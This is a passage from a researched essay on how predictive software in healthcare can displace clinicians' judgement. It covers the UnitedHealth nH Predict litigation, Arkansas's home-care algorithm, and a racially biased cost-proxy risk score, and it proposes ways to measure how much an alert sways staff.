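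In a series for the medical news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) describe how the software works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software searches a database of six million patients for similar people. It produces a report with an estimated length of stay, a target discharge date and the help the patient will probably need afterwards. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and trouble swallowing, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

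Under the formal rules, only doctors can refuse care. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that its case managers ("care coordinators") are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals who may approve care but not deny it. If a case manager can't tell whether a stay still qualifies, one of about 122 physicians ("medical directors") reviews the case. The company maintains that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted stays "are estimates only".

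STAT's reporters found much less freedom in practice. For 2022, internal documents set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. The 2023 target was less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. One case manager had 27 patients. If each was projected to stay 17 days, the total would be 459 days and the 1% allowance about four and a half days. Giving one patient an extra week would exceed that allowance unless the others left early by a combined total of about two and a half days.

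UnitedHealth told STAT that the target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into why someone missed it, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. Even if that is accurate, a target for the group still gives a case manager a reason to resist each extension. NaviHealth fired Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, in 2023, and she said the reasons included missing this target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

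Other former employees said that managers challenged them when they tried to extend care past the predicted date. A training document gave case managers a reply to use when a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They could say that the projection came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair if the insurer is willing to consider the answer, but it meant that the nurse who had examined the patient had to prove that the average didn't apply.

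STAT reported that naviHealth told case managers to schedule reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date nH Predict projected. UnitedHealth acknowledges that case managers use nH Predict to help set review dates, but says they make the final choice using clinical judgement. Even a physician who ignores the forecast could therefore be deciding whether to end payment on a date the forecast helped set.

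Some physicians apparently did take the prediction into account. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to records that STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director had cited the prediction two days earlier in concluding that she no longer qualified for coverage. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". But Walter's stay was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and she had a different insurer, so her case isn't evidence of what UnitedHealth's reviewers do.

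In 2021, case managers complained that a physician had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said that it trains its physicians to read the whole file and that it did not know of the complaints.

The date could change, as it did for Gloria Bent's husband, who was recovering from brain surgery. Bent said that before the nursing home had assessed him, naviHealth told her he would leave on 4 July 2022. The company dropped that date and first tried to end payment on 23 July. Bent won two appeals, but the company refused payment a third time a few days later, and she lost that appeal. A former case manager told STAT that after a successful appeal the company almost always issued another refusal at the next review. NaviHealth said there could be good reasons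 for this, such as a family finishing a wheelchair ramp, and that it sometimes disagreed with the appeal decision.

Several of these former employees thought the software was useful but objected to how managers used it. Similarly, nurses at the English hospital with the red clocks had worked with the same score and schedule for some time before a target made it hard to depart from them. The company's own documents are good evidence of its targets, but the evidence for how physicians decided is weaker and comes mostly from a handful of former staff.

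### What the Lokken plaintiffs allege

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. His estate and seven other plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth paid for his nursing home from 1 to 20 July and then decided that more days were not medically necessary, although his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and poor movement. It also alleges that his appeals failed and that his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the home a year later.

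The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of medical professionals, and disciplined or fired employees who departed from its predictions. They rely on STAT's reporting for the targets, so the complaint is not independent evidence of them. The complaint also doesn't give the length of stay predicted for Lokken, so readers can't tell from it whether his payments stopped on the date the software predicted.

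The lawsuit is best known for claiming that the software has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this figure on appeals, alleging that over 90% of the refusals that patients challenge are reversed. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong.

Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that across Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 100 refusals, about 12 led to an appeal and about 10 were overturned. Nobody appealed the other 88, so the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all 88 were correct, to about 98%, if all 88 were mistaken.

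The true rate could be anywhere between these extremes. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the refusals that weren't appealed sounder than those that were. But some patients are too ill or confused to appeal, or have nobody to help them, and the refusals they receive may be just as bad. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor has sent in better records. To estimate the error rate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed.

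Even that would measure the insurer's decisions, not the software's predictions. A physician can wrongly refuse care without looking at a forecast, and the insurer can keep paying for a patient's care even when the forecast is badly wrong.

(The complaint's other well-known figure, that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.)

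Comparing the predictions with actual stays wouldn't show whether they match the care patients need, either. If an insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient can't afford day 18, she leaves on day 17 and the prediction appears correct. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable", because it also depends on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can pay. A model trained on past stays learns when patients left, and some left before they were well.

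### Where the case stands

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on these matters. He let two contract claims continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care.

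In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017. The documents cover how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and medical directors, and of any savings it expected from buying naviHealth. She refused to make it produce the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the software.

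This division makes sense if the dispute is about integration. The source code would show how the software arrives at 17 days, but the personnel records are more likely to show what happened to a case manager who asked for 25 days.

Elkins also cited a 2024 US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company adopted the software and naviHealth's management of these cases together, so it is unclear from the increase which of them was responsible.

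Hilton (2026) reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim* that UnitedHealth had until 29 April to produce the documents. In September, Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The defence matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums that they say were too high for the service they got. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and a trial could begin in December 2027. Elkins told the parties in September to propose later dates for some deadlines.

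No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care. Elkins expressly left that question for later.

### Hours of help at home in Arkansas

In UnitedHealth's system, a case manager could at least ask for more days of care. Arkansas took that option away from the nurses who assessed disabled people for home care under Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

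Colin Lecher's investigation for The Verge, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help to get out of bed, wash and eat. When she joined the state's programme in 2008, a nurse assessed her and gave her 56 hours of help a week, the maximum. In 2016, another assessor entered her answers into a computer. Her new allowance was 32 hours, a cut of 43%, and the assessor could not change it.

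The input was a long questionnaire about the person's health and abilities. The algorithm used about 60 of the items to put each person into a category, and each category came with a fixed number of hours of care. Nurses had previously used their own discretion to turn an assessment into hours. Under the new system, their opinion of how much help someone needed no longer affected the result. This is a clear case of displacement, even though nurses still visited and asked the questions.

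The state had a reasonable argument for the change, since two nurses could give different hours of care to people with the same needs, and a formula would treat those people alike. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who helped design the system, defended it as a fair way to divide limited resources. Some people also gained hours.

But a formula also applies its mistakes consistently. The Arkansas software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. People found the error only after lawyers in the litigation made the state explain its calculations. A nurse with discretion might have noticed that 32 hours made no sense for someone who couldn't get out of bed alone.

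Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the system in federal and state courts. The federal case concerned the state's failure to explain the cuts properly to the people affected. In the state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in 2017 that stopped the state from applying the algorithm to the plaintiffs. The following year, Judge Wendell Griffen struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change.

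These rulings helped people who had lost hours, but they were about notice and procedure. No court held that a state must let a nurse depart from a formula. Arkansas could adopt another formula if it gave proper notice, and in 2019 it moved to a new assessment method that allots standard amounts of time to particular tasks.

### A score that measured spending

Health systems can also use a forecast to ration care that patients don't know exists. Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how one large academic hospital chose whom to enrol. Its data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

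The model used a year of insurance claims, along with details such as age and sex but not race, to produce a risk score. The programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it gave the patient's primary care doctor some background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them. It did not prompt doctors about patients below that level.

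The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, which the developer used as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If the programme had ranked people by illness, the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

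Doctors know how ill their patients are, so their review should have been a chance to correct this. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same number of people at each score but picked them at random, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest people at each score, as judged by a model that predicted chronic conditions. The doctors thus achieved about a tenth of the improvement possible without changing how many people enrolled at each score.

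The doctors were free to disagree, as far as the study shows. Nobody gave them a target or threatened to discipline them, though rules about insurance and where patients lived also affected enrolment. Their review may have changed so little because the error was in how patients were ranked, and each doctor saw only one patient at a time. A doctor considering a man at the 80th percentile can't tell that another doctor's patient, at the 50th, is sicker and will never come up for review.

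The main change since then is the choice of what to predict. The researchers contacted the developer, which confirmed the problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. At the automatic threshold, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer replaced the cost prediction with one that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. News reports identified the developer as Optum, the division of UnitedHealth that bought naviHealth a year later.

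Since May 2025, a federal anti-discrimination rule has also required hospitals and insurers that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule would have applied to this score because it used age and sex. But a hospital that only checked whether race was an input would have missed the bias, which came from what the score predicted.

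### Signature or substance?

Medicare law has long rejected rules of thumb. In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case that Ross and Herman describe, a judge ruled that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy. Rules in force since January 2024 apply the same principle to Medicare Advantage insurers that use software. An insurer must decide whether care is necessary from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review a refusal on medical grounds.

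The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to forecast how long a patient will need to stay, but must not stop paying for care because of "that prediction alone". A clinician must first reassess the patient. Because this bars only decisions based on the prediction alone, an insurer can still combine the prediction with a brief look at the file and call the result an individual assessment.

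The best-known state law on the subject is California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025. Arizona, Nebraska and Texas now have comparable laws.

| Law | Who or what may refuse care | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1120** | Only a licensed physician or other competent professional; software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances; software may not rely solely on group data |
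| **Arizona HB 2175** | The insurer's medical director must individually review a refusal on medical grounds | The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| **Nebraska LB 77** | Software may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds | Insurers must disclose that they use such software |
| **Texas SB 815** | Software may not make a refusal, "wholly or partly" | The state insurance regulator may inspect how the insurer uses the software |

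All of these laws prevent software from refusing care on medical grounds by itself, so a person must sign any such refusal. Nebraska's law requires little more. California, Arizona and Medicare also specify what the reviewer must consider or require the reviewer's judgement to be independent. Texas's wording is the broadest, but it's unclear whether software that only chooses the day on which a physician decides has "partly" made the refusal.

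A physician can satisfy a signature rule very quickly. Potter describes a lawsuit against another large insurer, Cigna, over a system that allegedly let its doctors refuse claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. If the allegation is true, a doctor signed every refusal and could not have considered any patient's circumstances. The Arizona and California laws and Medicare's rule would prohibit this, but a law that only required a human decision might not.

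UnitedHealth's arrangement would probably comply with Medicare's rule and every law in the table if it works as the company describes, with physicians making every refusal, assessing each patient individually and not relying on the forecast. But none of these laws specifically bans a target for keeping stays close to the forecast, or a second refusal a few days after a successful appeal. They regulate the physician's final decision, while most of the pressure STAT reported was on the case managers who decided earlier which patients to refer and when.

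State laws also can't do much for patients like Lokken, because federal law largely overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in Lokken's case for that reason. The state laws wouldn't have helped the patients in the other two cases either. Arkansas was setting hours in a public programme, and the care-management programme hadn't refused anyone anything, so a patient whose score was too low got no letter and had no decision to appeal.

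## How to measure whether judgement still counts

An insurer can easily prove that a physician signed a refusal, but it is harder to prove that the physician's opinion affected the decision. The same is true of a nurse who responds to an alert. Whether a tool has displaced clinical judgement depends on what care the patient would have received if the clinician had thought otherwise, which nobody can observe in a single case. A hospital can estimate this over many cases if it finds out what clinicians think before they see an alert and what they do for similar patients when no alert appears.

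### Two working measures

An alert's pull is the difference it makes to what staff do. For patients whose score crosses the threshold,

pull = (action rate with the output shown) − (action rate with the output hidden).

Sensitivity to judgement is the difference that the clinician's own opinion makes once there is an alert:

sensitivity = (action rate when the clinician's prior view is to act) − (action rate when it is not).

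The prior view is what the clinician thought before seeing the output. A sensitivity of 1 means that clinicians act exactly when they already thought they should, and 0 means that their prior view makes no difference. These are working definitions, not established measures. They apply to one action at a time, since an alert may determine whether a team comes but not what treatment the patient gets.

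Suppose three wards each get 100 alerts, and the action is to call the rapid response team. All the figures are invented.

| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts on which clinicians would act anyway | 40 | 40 | 97 |
| Calls made for those patients | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 97 of 97 |
| Calls made for the other patients | 12 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 0 of 3 |
| Sensitivity to judgement | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05 | 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00 |
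| Alerts overridden | 50% | 3% | 3% |

Staff on ward B called the team for 57 patients whom they would otherwise have left alone, so their own judgement had little effect. Staff on ward C called the team for 97 patients, all of whom they thought needed it. Each ward overrode three alerts, so a manager who saw only the 3% override rate could not tell whether staff had agreed with the alerts or set aside their own judgement. That manager would probably worry most about ward A, where staff overrode half of the alerts.

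When the hospital hides the output, wards A and B each call the team for 39 out of 100 similar patients. The pull is 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 on ward A and 0.97 − 0.39 = 0.58 on ward B. If ward C's staff would call the team for about 97 patients with or without the output, its alert has no pull and probably wastes their time.

A hundred alerts are enough to tell wards A and B apart by their sensitivity, but ward C's perfect figure is based on only three patients. If its staff followed the alert half the time when they disagreed with it, there would still be a one in eight chance that they kept to their own judgement in all three cases. A modest pull also takes many patients to measure. A hospital would need about 320 patients with the output shown and another 320 with it hidden to have an 80% chance of detecting ward A's pull of 0.11.

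Sensitivity can be low even when the rule hasn't overruled the clinician. A nurse may see an alert, go back to the patient, notice that he is confused and change her mind, so that her call follows her revised judgement. To find out whether an alert changed what staff thought or only what they did, the hospital has to ask for their judgement again after the alert and before the action. If ward B's staff still thought most of the 57 calls were pointless, the rule was displacing their judgement. This second answer is less reliable, because a number on a screen can sway people, as it did in the pathology experiment, and because staff may claim to agree with a rule they have to follow anyway.

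### How researchers measure reliance

Experiments on AI advice use several similar measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments. Eight reported the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's advice. On the three wards it would be 50%, 97% and 97%, so it has the same weakness as the override rate. Eight reported the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. The switch fraction differs across the three wards, at 20%, 95% and 0%.

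*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance, the closest published measure to sensitivity, as the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. Cases of agreement don't count, because nobody can tell whose recommendation the person followed. For alerts, this probability is the second term in the formula for sensitivity. The first term matters too, because a ward so short of staff that it answered one alert in five, whatever anyone thought of the patient, would have the same reliance as ward A but a sensitivity of 0.

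Unlike sensitivity, two other measures show whether the clinicians were right, but they can be calculated only when the correct answer is known. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose that 10 of the 60 patients whom clinicians on wards A and B would have left alone needed the team. Ward A calls the team for eight of them and four others, while ward B calls it for all 10 and 47 others. Relative AI reliance is 0.80 on ward A and 1.00 on ward B. Relative self-reliance is 46/50, or 0.92, on ward A and 3/50, or 0.06, on ward B. Among these 60 patients, ward B reaches two more who need help and makes 43 more needless calls. That could be worthwhile if missing a patient who needs help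 is more than about 21 times as bad as a needless call. Ward B displaces judgement either way, but whether it should depends on how the two harms compare, as with the threshold for ovarian surgery.

Guo and colleagues also separate two reasons why people do worse than they could with an AI. Some follow it too often or too rarely, and others follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Ward B has the first problem, so loosening the rule might help. Ward A has the second. Its staff made 12 calls against their prior view, enough to reach all 10 patients, but reached only eight, so they need better ways to tell which alerts to believe.

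For answers on a scale, such as a dose or a percentage, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the AI's answer. The pathology experiment used this type of measure.

These formulas apply to hospitals better than the experiments' results do. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. How much online volunteers typically rely on an AI is poor evidence of how much a nurse would, because a nurse has a protocol to follow and a supervisor to answer to. But hospitals could copy the method used in 20 of the experiments, which recorded people's own answers before showing them the AI's.

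### Hiding the output from some staff

When a model runs in silent mode, a hospital can measure what staff already do for the patients it would flag by counting how often they call the team, change a drug or arrange a transfer without seeing the score. Few hospitals seem to do this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. The trials overwhelmingly reported technical accuracy, with less on how people would interact with the model.

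The extra counting takes little work, but a silent trial needs enough patients, secure data storage and people who understand the model. Such a trial can't measure pull, because nobody sees the output. The hospital could compare the silent months with the months after launch, but other things may have changed. On eight wards of Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, calls to the rapid response team rose from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. An evaluator might have credited that rise to a new alert introduced during those years.

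Deciding at random whether to show an alert avoids this problem. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef and colleagues, 2014) took place on those same eight wards. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, a computer decided at random whether to send the alert to the response team's nurse or hide it from everyone. The nurse had to respond to every alert she received within 20 minutes. The table shows what happened to the 571 patients, and the difference between the two groups shows how much the alert changed each action.

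| Action | Alert sent | Alert hidden | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response nurse phoned the patient's physician | 28.7% | 19.6% | 0.09 |
| Staff started continuous heart monitoring | 69.2% | 61.8% | 0.07 |
| Physician ordered new antibiotics | 32.2% | 42.5% | −0.10 |
| Patient moved to intensive care | 17.8% | 18.2% | 0.00 |

The alert led to more phone calls and perhaps more monitoring, but decisions about intensive care did not change. The researchers could not explain the drop in antibiotic use, and one or two differences may be due to chance because so many actions were compared. A hospital should therefore decide in advance which actions matter most.

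A larger trial shows that a high rate of compliance can be misleading. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto et al., 2023) studied 5,060 hospital patients with sudden kidney injury who were taking drugs that might make it worse. The alert came from a rule about blood tests, not a prediction model, but the method of measuring its effect is the same. Among patients on anti-inflammatory painkillers, physicians stopped the drug within a day in 82% of cases with the alert and 79% without it, so the alert accounted for little of the high rate. Across all the drugs, the rates were 61.1% with the alert and 55.9% without it, a pull of 0.05.

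Sometimes a model's output barely changes what clinicians do. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial by Scott and colleagues of an alert for septic shock. Staff gave the early treatment in 39.0% of cases when they could see the alert and 38.9% when they could not.

The method works outside hospitals too. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues randomised whether judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. When the assessment recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it, a pull of about 0.08, but their decisions became no more accurate. Following the assessment alone would have produced more errors than the judges made on two of the three outcomes, mostly by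 requiring bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A much stronger pull would therefore have moved the judges towards a less accurate source.

Courts never find out what a person who couldn't pay bail would have done if released, just as hospitals never find out what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare error rates with and without the assessment, because random assignment made the two groups of cases alike on average.

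### What random display costs

Hiding the alert for some patients means they go without a warning that might have helped them. This is easier to defend before a full launch, when no patient has the alert yet, than after staff have come to depend on it. Physicians may also apply what they learn from one patient's alert to a patient whose alert is hidden. This contamination makes the alert's influence look smaller. In the kidney trial, the alert's effect did not fade over time or with the number of alerts a physician had seen, so contamination was probably slight.

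A hospital can avoid most contamination by randomising whole wards or clinicians, though this usually requires more patients. It needs the same design to find out whether alerts make staff less watchful, because less watchful staff would affect every patient on the ward, including those whose alerts the hospital had hidden.

The technical work of testing alerts is becoming routine. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) explains how NYU Langone Health built quick randomised tests of alerts into its record system. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* reports that a new version of the flu vaccination alert changed little at first. After NYU removed the dismissal button and stopped the alert from appearing in procedural areas, alerts fell from 23.1 per patient per day to 7.3, with no drop in vaccination orders.

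Hospitals can also randomise the form of an alert. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* describes a trial with 596 clinician encounters that compared pop-up warnings with warnings that did not interrupt the clinician, both based on the same suicide-risk model. Clinicians assessed the patient's risk in person significantly more often after a pop-up. Such a trial measures how much the interruption adds to a warning's influence on clinicians, not how much the model itself influences them.

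If a hospital cannot randomise, it can estimate an alert's pull from the jump in the action rate at the threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did for escalations at Stanford. Every patient who qualifies for an alert still gets one. But this method measures the pull only for patients near the threshold, and if the hospital attaches several responses to the same threshold, the jump will combine their effects.

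Comparing alerts that staff acted on with alerts they ignored is a mistake, because clinicians' judgement decides which patients are in each group. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* made this comparison in 2,906 patients who triggered an alert. Review was optional, and clinicians reassessed or treated 48.4% of the patients within 24 hours. Of this group, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. Clinicians may have passed over patients who were dying and beyond help. Other patients may have had an arrest before anyone could reach them, and so been counted as ignored. The researchers adjusted for measured differences, but the data often don't include a clinician's reasons for ignoring an alert.

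### Asking clinicians what they think

To measure sensitivity, the hospital needs to record the clinician's view before the output appears. Wilson, Natali and colleagues call this order human-first in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*. On a ward, if the system asks a nurse for her opinion only when a score crosses the threshold, the question itself alerts her. The hospital can avoid this by asking about a mixture of flagged and unflagged patients at a fixed time, such as the start of a shift. If each answer takes 20 seconds, ten patients take just over three minutes. But some answers will be out of date by the time an alert appears, and a nurse who has just given an opinion may defend it more firmly than usual.

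Even with good answers, sensitivity is only a correlation. If a response team ignores the ward nurse but recognises the same sick patients that she does, its actions will match her opinions and sensitivity will be high. Comparing patients with similar scores reduces this problem. A stronger check uses differences between clinicians. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention studies that use near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient decision-makers. If shifts rotate without regard to how ill the patients are, a hospital could compare nurses who often call for help with nurses who seldom do. If their patients receive the same care at the same scores, the nurses' judgement isn't affecting that care.

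Override reasons are easier to collect, since many record systems can prompt clinicians for one when they dismiss an alert. The reasons can show, for example, that a threshold is wrong for patients with chronic lung disease. But on ward B the system would collect only three reasons, and none would explain the 57 calls that staff made against their own judgement. A hospital should therefore also ask staff, for a random sample of the alerts they accept, whether they would have done the same without the alert. Staff may misremember, and some will pick whichever answer is quickest to give.

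The last measure is how often clinicians act on their own initiative for patients below the threshold. If ward B's staff stopped calling the team about patients without an alert, neither the pull nor the sensitivity would change, because both cover only patients with alerts. A drop in these calls could mean that staff have become less watchful or that the alerts are catching more patients early. To find out which, the hospital has to check whether help now comes later than it used to for patients who deteriorate without ever triggering an alert. Such cases are rare on any one ward, so this could take a year or more.

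In the St. Louis trial, ward staff called the response team themselves for 19.9% of patients whose alert went to the team and 16.5% of patients whose alert was hidden. This is slightly reassuring, because staff did not call less often when the team had already been alerted. However, all of these patients had crossed the alert threshold, and the same staff worked with both groups.

### Why accuracy after launch misleads

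Hospitals usually monitor a model by checking whether its predictions still come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that this check can give the wrong answer once the score influences care.

Their example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients predicted to live longer. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people who benefit most from it.

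In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours, and 70 of them survive six months with or without treatment. Another 100 have fast tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with treatment but only 20 without it. Before the new policy, the model's AUROC, the accuracy measure from the sepsis studies, is 0.65. Afterwards, 20 more patients die, all with a poor predicted outlook, and the AUROC rises to 0.75, so anyone who tracked only AUROC would think the launch had gone well.

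A good alert can make its model look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients, and without any action 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 18 of the other 900. If the alert leads to treatment that saves half of the 40, the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.72, and the share of correct alerts falls from 40% to 20%. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was preventing 20 emergencies in every 1,000 patients.

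The meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whether the model predicts a good or bad outcome and whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise means harm in two of the four combinations and benefit in the other two. They assume a single yes-or-no predictor and a uniform earlier policy, so a real hospital can't just look up its own case, but the warning against treating every rise as a benefit applies more widely.

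More surprisingly, they show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after launch, then acting on it has not changed the outcome it predicts. Either staff treat everyone as they did before, or changing some patients' treatment makes no difference to their outcomes. In the ward alert example, the model gives the flagged patients a 40% risk, but the alert works, so only 20% of them deteriorate and the prediction does not match the observed rate.

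This problem grows as the alert changes care for more patients. On ward C, staff would do the same without the model, so outcomes are still a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On ward B, the alert changes care for more than half of the flagged patients, and if that care works, their outcomes are a poor guide to the model's accuracy. Outcome data are therefore least useful in hospitals where the model has displaced judgement, even though those hospitals have the most reason to check it.

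Clinicians' actions can also distort the score itself. For example, an order for antibiotics can raise a sepsis score. To allow for this, *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* set its reference time at 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures.

When a score guides care, it alters the outcomes that developers later use to update the model. Keeping a small random group of patients whose care the score does not guide would solve much of this problem. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose such a group in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. A bigger group gives a better update but leaves more people without the score's benefit, so they show how to calculate the best size, using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, as an example. The same patients could also serve as the cases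 where the score is hidden when measuring how far it pulls clinicians' judgement.

### Should hospitals measure outcomes instead?

Patients care about getting better, and may not mind whether a nurse's opinion contributed. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers focus too much on measuring trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, and too little on measuring clinical value. Clinicians often use part of a recommendation, which a yes-or-no measure cannot record. In experiments they usually see the AI's advice at a convenient moment, while a real alert may arrive after they have placed the order. Wrong advice may still prompt a useful test, and clinicians may use a prediction in ways its designers never planned, such as to explain a decision to a colleague.

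The evidence on outcomes is thin. A University of Toronto study reported by HealthDay (2026) found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. If a hospital can afford only one good study, it should test whether patients do better with the model.

But outcomes alone don't show why an alert succeeded or failed. In the kidney trial, 23.1% of patients with the alert died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days, compared with 25.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The alert changed the drug decision for only about five patients in 100, which helps to explain the weak result. If stopping the drug had prevented a bad outcome in one in five of those patients, the rate of bad outcomes would have fallen by about one percentage point, which even a trial of this size could easily miss. A hospital that knew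 only the outcomes might conclude that stopping the drugs was useless, when physicians were mostly stopping them already.

The trial also supports part of the criticism. Patients on drugs that reduce stomach acid did better with the alert, but Wilson and colleagues estimated that stopping those drugs accounted for only about a tenth of the benefit. If the benefit was real, most of it came from something else physicians did after seeing the alert, which we would miss if we measured only how much the alert changed decisions about those drugs.

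Even when outcomes improve, a hospital has to decide how much discretion to leave its staff. Deaths fell at RWJBarnabas, but nobody knows whether bypassing the ward contributed. Measuring pull and sensitivity wouldn't answer that question by itself, but it would show how much the new routing had changed.

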